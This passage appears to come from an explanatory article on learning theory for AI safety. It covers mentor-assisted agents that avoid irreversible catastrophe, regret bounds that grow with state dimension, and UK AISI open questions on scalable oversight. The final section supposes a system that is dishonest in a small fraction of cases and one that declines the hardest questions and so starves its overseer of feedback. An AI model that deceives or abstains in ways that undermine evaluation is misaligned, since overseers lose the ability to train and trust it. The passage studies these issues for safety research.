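Suppose instead that the best policy in Π differs from the mentor's on 1% of inputs. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 mistakes instead of 100. At a risk of up to 0.0001 each, the bound on the total risk rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Demanding closer matches in step 3 would not solve the problem. If mistakes stay at 1% of rounds, the allowed distance has to shrink faster than 1/T to bring the total risk to zero, and the agent would need more than T saved answers to cover even a one-dimensional interval that closely.

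The impossibility theorem also rules out a general guarantee that the agent will match a mentor with an arbitrary policy. An agnostic guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy in Π instead of with the mentor, but Plaut and colleagues do not give one. Their result relaxes the independence assumption that Taylor and colleagues criticised but still requires a correct hypothesis.

### When there is no way back

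The 2024 paper ended with the question of whether an agent can earn a high reward, as well as avoid catastrophe, when its actions have permanent effects. Plaut and three co-authors answered yes in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, where the agent can again ask a mentor for help.

Their simplest example, "Heaven or Hell", shows why the agent needs a mentor. One action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. An agent that has to try an action to learn about it may get the low reward forever after its first attempt. As in the factory example, regret measured on the states that occurred would not count this loss. The 2025 paper therefore compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned acting alone from the same starting state.

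The algorithm again asks random questions and checks for unfamiliar states. The proof has three steps, shown here for a million rounds and states described by one number, ignoring the same factors as before.

1. **Few labels.** An algorithm that sees every label makes only a small number of mistakes when some policy in Π is always right. If it sees about 31,600 randomly chosen labels instead, the number rises by a factor of T divided by the number of labels, to about 32.
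2. **Cheap mistakes.** The agent asks for help unless the mentor has taken the proposed action in a state within 0.001. The 32 mistakes therefore add at most about 3.2% to the total risk.
3. **Permanent effects.** Local generalization now applies to the next state, so a borrowed action changes the probabilities of where the agent goes by only a small amount. The total chance of ending up on a worse path than the mentor's is about 3.2%. At worst, this costs the reward of all million rounds, so the expected loss is about 31,600.

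The first step depends on realizability. According to the paper, the usual agnostic bounds, which grow like √T, are too weak for the final step to give a useful guarantee.

The lost reward and the number of questions both grow like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a state. Both shrink toward zero as a fraction of T, but very slowly when n is large.

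| Features (n) | Growth rate | Bound on questions, and on lost reward, in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 (3.2%) |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 (10%) |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 316,000 (32%) |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 534,000 (53%) |

With ten features, the bound does not fall to 1% until T reaches 10^44. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and the number it needs to have a similar example near every point in the space grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper suggests that starting with a dataset could greatly reduce the number of answers needed.

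Earlier regret guarantees for agents that ask for help in such environments required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about all of them. The 2025 result allows infinitely many states, but the agent must measure exactly how close a new state is to earlier ones. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The algorithm also needs to know Π and observe the full state, and the paper describes it as not ready for practical use.

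### Open questions about abstention

Many of the problems UK AISI lists concern *scalable oversight*, which means rewarding the right behaviour in AI systems even when people can't judge it efficiently themselves. Some proposed methods are proven to make a system honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. At ε = 0.001, a system that answers 100,000 questions a day could be dishonest in 100 of them. The institute asks how to keep the error rate this low after deployment, when the questions may change, and how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases.

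It raises the possibility of applying something like online training to the actions a system is considering, before the system takes any of them. Taylor's scheme and the mentor algorithms also intervene before the agent acts, but they rely on an explicit list of predictors or a reliable measure of similarity.

A system could also abstain, but if it declines the hardest or most dangerous questions, its overseer has no answers to evaluate on those questions, which limits training. The institute asks for methods that let a system decline while the overseer still learns as much as possible and the human's overall regret stays bounded. It also asks whether an oversight method could itself abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret.

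Goel and colleagues' abstaining learner solves a much simpler version of this problem, in which the learner knows the distribution of ordinary examples and some rule in its class is always right.

The institute also asks whether theory can connect an adversary's power to the severity of the harm it can cause, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommended dose 100 times too high. A bound on the number of mistakes counts each of these as one mistake. Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake, but only if a 100-fold overdose counts as very different from anything the mentor has recommended in a similar case.
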